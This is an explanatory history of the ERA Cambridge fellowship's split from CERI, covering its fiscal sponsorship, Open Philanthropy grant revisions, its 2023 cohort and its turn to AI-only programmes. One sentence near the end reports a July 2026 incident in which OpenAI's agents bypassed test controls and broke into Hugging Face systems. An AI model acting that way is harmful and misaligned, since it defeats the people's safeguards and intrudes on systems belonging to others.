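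*Seeking Expressions of Interest for Special Projects Next Year*, a notice by Kieran Greig and Matthew Fargo posted under the name kierangreig (2023), sets out the terms. For a fee, Rethink Priorities shared its tax-exempt status with a project and oversaw its finances, while the project's founders kept control of decisions. Rethink Priorities could also receive grants, run payroll, employ staff through its British or American entities and help with visas. Projects had to sign an agreement and follow its employment practices. Shiralkar could therefore decide what the fellowship did, but Rethink Priorities had legal responsibilities for how it operated. ERA offered the 2023 fellows a "salary", so Rethink Priorities may have been their formal employer, though the word alone doesn't prove it.

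The sponsorship seems to have ended within about a year. Rethink Priorities' *Special Projects* page describes ERA as a former member of the scheme and "now an independent nonprofit organization". The page has figures up to the end of 2023 and an invitation to new projects "as of early 2024", so ERA probably became a separate legal entity between the summer of 2023 and early 2024, unless Rethink Priorities added the note about ERA later.

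ERA's *Privacy & Data Protection Policy*, current in 2026, is consistent with ERA being a separate organisation. It refers to ERA's directors and employees and makes ERA responsible for applicants' data. But it gives no company or charity number, and one passage mentions "the ED of the project", which looks like a leftover from the sponsored period.

BERI has no recorded role in the fellowship's move from CERI to ERA. The launch announcement mentions BERI only in its list of confusing names. In July 2023, Shiralkar thanked four people at Rethink Priorities for their support and named Open Philanthropy as the funder. By then, Rethink Priorities was offering ERA much of the help that BERI gave to university groups. Leaving the university may also have made ERA a less natural candidate for BERI's open calls.

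The Rethink Priorities arrangement weakens the argument that BERI can't have held the 2022 grant because Open Philanthropy named CERI as the recipient. Open Philanthropy also named ERA as the recipient of its 2023 grant, when ERA had a fiscal sponsor that could receive grants for it. The funder's records can evidently name a project without naming its sponsor, so CERI could also have had an unnamed sponsor, which could have been BERI. BERI's 2022 filing still makes this unlikely.

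### The money after the split

Open Philanthropy continued to pay for the fellowship. Good Ventures' *Existential Risk Alliance — Cambridge Fellowship (2023)* puts its first grant to ERA in January 2023, a month after the launch. The current amount is £661,720, or about $822,620.

That comes to about $26,500 for each of the 31 fellows in 2023, a quarter more than the 2022 average, although the programme was two weeks shorter. At the advertised salary of £31,200 a year, each fellow would have earned £4,800 for eight weeks, and the whole cohort about £149,000, less than a quarter of the grant. ERA also provided accommodation, travel and office space, and its staff included an executive director, an associate director and a research manager for each subject.

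Open Philanthropy has revised several of the grants since it first published them.

| Grant | Award date | Earlier amount | Later amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERA, 2023 fellowship | January 2023 | About $1 million, implied by the EA Forum's totals | £661,720 ($822,620) |
| CERI, student group expenses | December 2023 | £39,270 ($50,006) | £24,551 ($31,263) |
| ERA, 2024 AI fellowship | January 2024 | £809,000 ($1,015,101) | £611,738 ($767,585) |
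| ERA, two AI fellowships and a conference | For 2025 | £1,876,458 ($2,344,072) | No revision shown |

The large grants went with the fellowship when it left CERI, as the student group's grant shows most clearly. Open Philanthropy originally put that grant at £39,270, and Good Ventures' *Cambridge Existential Risk Initiative — Student Group Expenses* records a change to £24,551 in September 2025. Even the original amount was a small fraction of what ERA was getting.

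The records of the AI fellowship's grant are messier. Good Ventures' *Existential Risk Alliance* gives £809,000 and converts it to $1,015,101. Open Philanthropy's *Existential Risk Alliance Cambridge AI Fellowship* gives the same amount in pounds but only $832,814, which implies an exchange rate of $1.03 to the pound instead of $1.25. Someone probably lowered the dollar figure and forgot to change the pounds. The £611,738 figure matches the original exchange rate, so it looks like a later, more careful correction.

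The date of this grant is also uncertain. Good Ventures gives January 2024, but Open Philanthropy's *ERA AI Fellowships 2025* refers to support in April 2024. These are probably two dates for the same award, perhaps the decision and the payment, although a separate April grant is possible.

These revisions better explain the $240,000 discrepancy in CERI's 2022 funding. The EA Forum's *Existential Risk Alliance* put Open Philanthropy's combined funding for CERI and ERA at about $1,750,000 as of December 2023. Subtracting the "nearly $750,000" for CERI leaves about $1 million for ERA, well above today's figure of $822,620. The ERA grant's page lists a change in April 2025.

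Open Philanthropy seems to have reduced the 2023 grant after the forum's editors copied the amount, and may have done the same with the 2022 grant. Unspent money is the obvious reason for such reductions, but Open Philanthropy doesn't give a reason on its pages.

### The 2023 fellows

The first ERA fellowship ran from 3 July to 25 August 2023. Trinity College Cambridge's *Aspiring existential risk researchers complete summer fellowship programme* (2023) reported that 31 fellows, chosen from more than 600 applicants, came to Cambridge. Their subjects included climate tipping points, new AI architectures and catastrophic biological risks.

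ERA gave each fellow a research manager as well as a mentor. The manager helped them refine their idea and find a mentor before the summer, then met them every week. By the end of the first week, fellows had to write an abstract that included how their project would reduce existential risk. They presented their progress in week five and their results in week eight. Oscar Delaney and Hanna Pálya, who had worked together on DNA screening as fellows in 2022, returned as staff.

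Shiralkar told the college that publication was not the main aim. She wanted fellows to become better researchers and form a community.

In July 2023, Shiralkar expected the programme to have supported more than 60 fellows by the end of that summer. The recorded cohorts of 10, 24 and 31 confirm this, with a total of 65. By December 2026, ERA reported more than 200 researchers from over 30 countries across all its programmes. At least two-thirds of them must have joined after 2023, when ERA no longer ran the kind of fellowship CERI had started. ERA's overall alumni record is therefore a poor measure of what CERI achieved.

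### From several risks to AI

In 2023 ERA kept the five subject areas CERI had used the year before. In March 2024 it announced a fellowship on AI alone. *Announcing the Cambridge ERA AI Fellowship 2024* suggested projects on malicious use, competition between AI developers, failures within organisations and AI systems that escape human control. All five of that year's research managers worked on AI safety or governance.

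ERA said the change was partly due to its location. Cambridge had strong AI researchers, and ERA had formed partnerships with the university's Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence and with David Krueger's lab. Krueger was BERI's collaborator, but that doesn't mean BERI was involved in ERA. ERA also noted that four of six alumni it had profiled were still working on AI, and argued that people early in their careers could make a difference more easily in AI than in established fields such as nuclear risk or climate change.

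The alumni figures are weak support for the decision, because ERA chose which six to profile. The argument about newcomers is better, because a short fellowship is more useful in a field where someone can contribute soon afterwards, though ERA offered no comparison of how its nuclear, climate and AI fellows had fared. Funding may also have played a part, since Open Philanthropy's 2024 grant was specifically for research on AI risk. If the January award date is right, Open Philanthropy had agreed to an AI fellowship before ERA announced it, but it isn't clear which of them had the idea.

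Some of the staff also moved into AI. ERA's *Alumni outcomes* lists Delaney, who managed the biosecurity fellows in 2023, as now working on AI at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy.

Biosecurity later returned in a narrower form. In the summer of 2026 ERA planned a fellowship on the overlap between AI and biosecurity, alongside its main one. By December it also had an AI security programme, FASR, and 16 research managers across the three programmes, up from seven in 2023. Nuclear risk and climate change had not returned as subjects of their own.

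The call for the next main fellowship describes the coming two or three years as potentially critical. It cites a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents bypassed the controls on a cybersecurity test and broke into systems belonging to Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

### The programme in 2026

The main fellowship now lasts ten weeks, up from eight in 2025, and the next one starts on 18 January 2027. It has three tracks: technical AI safety, AI governance, and technical AI governance, which covers, for example, tools for checking whether developers are following the rules.

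According to ERA's *About the Fellowship*, fellows receive £10,000, or £1,000 a week, up from £600 a week in 2023. ERA also provides visa support, travel expenses and meals during working hours. The page doesn't list accommodation, so part of the increase may be meant for rent, although ERA promised lodging on its home page in August 2026. The strongest fellows can continue in funded research posts for six months or more. The page doesn't name the funder.

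Applying takes about two hours of essay writing, as it did under CERI, and only about a fifth of applicants reach an interview. ERA now saves time by first using large language models to score applications against numerical criteria, which staff test on a random sample. People then make the decisions.
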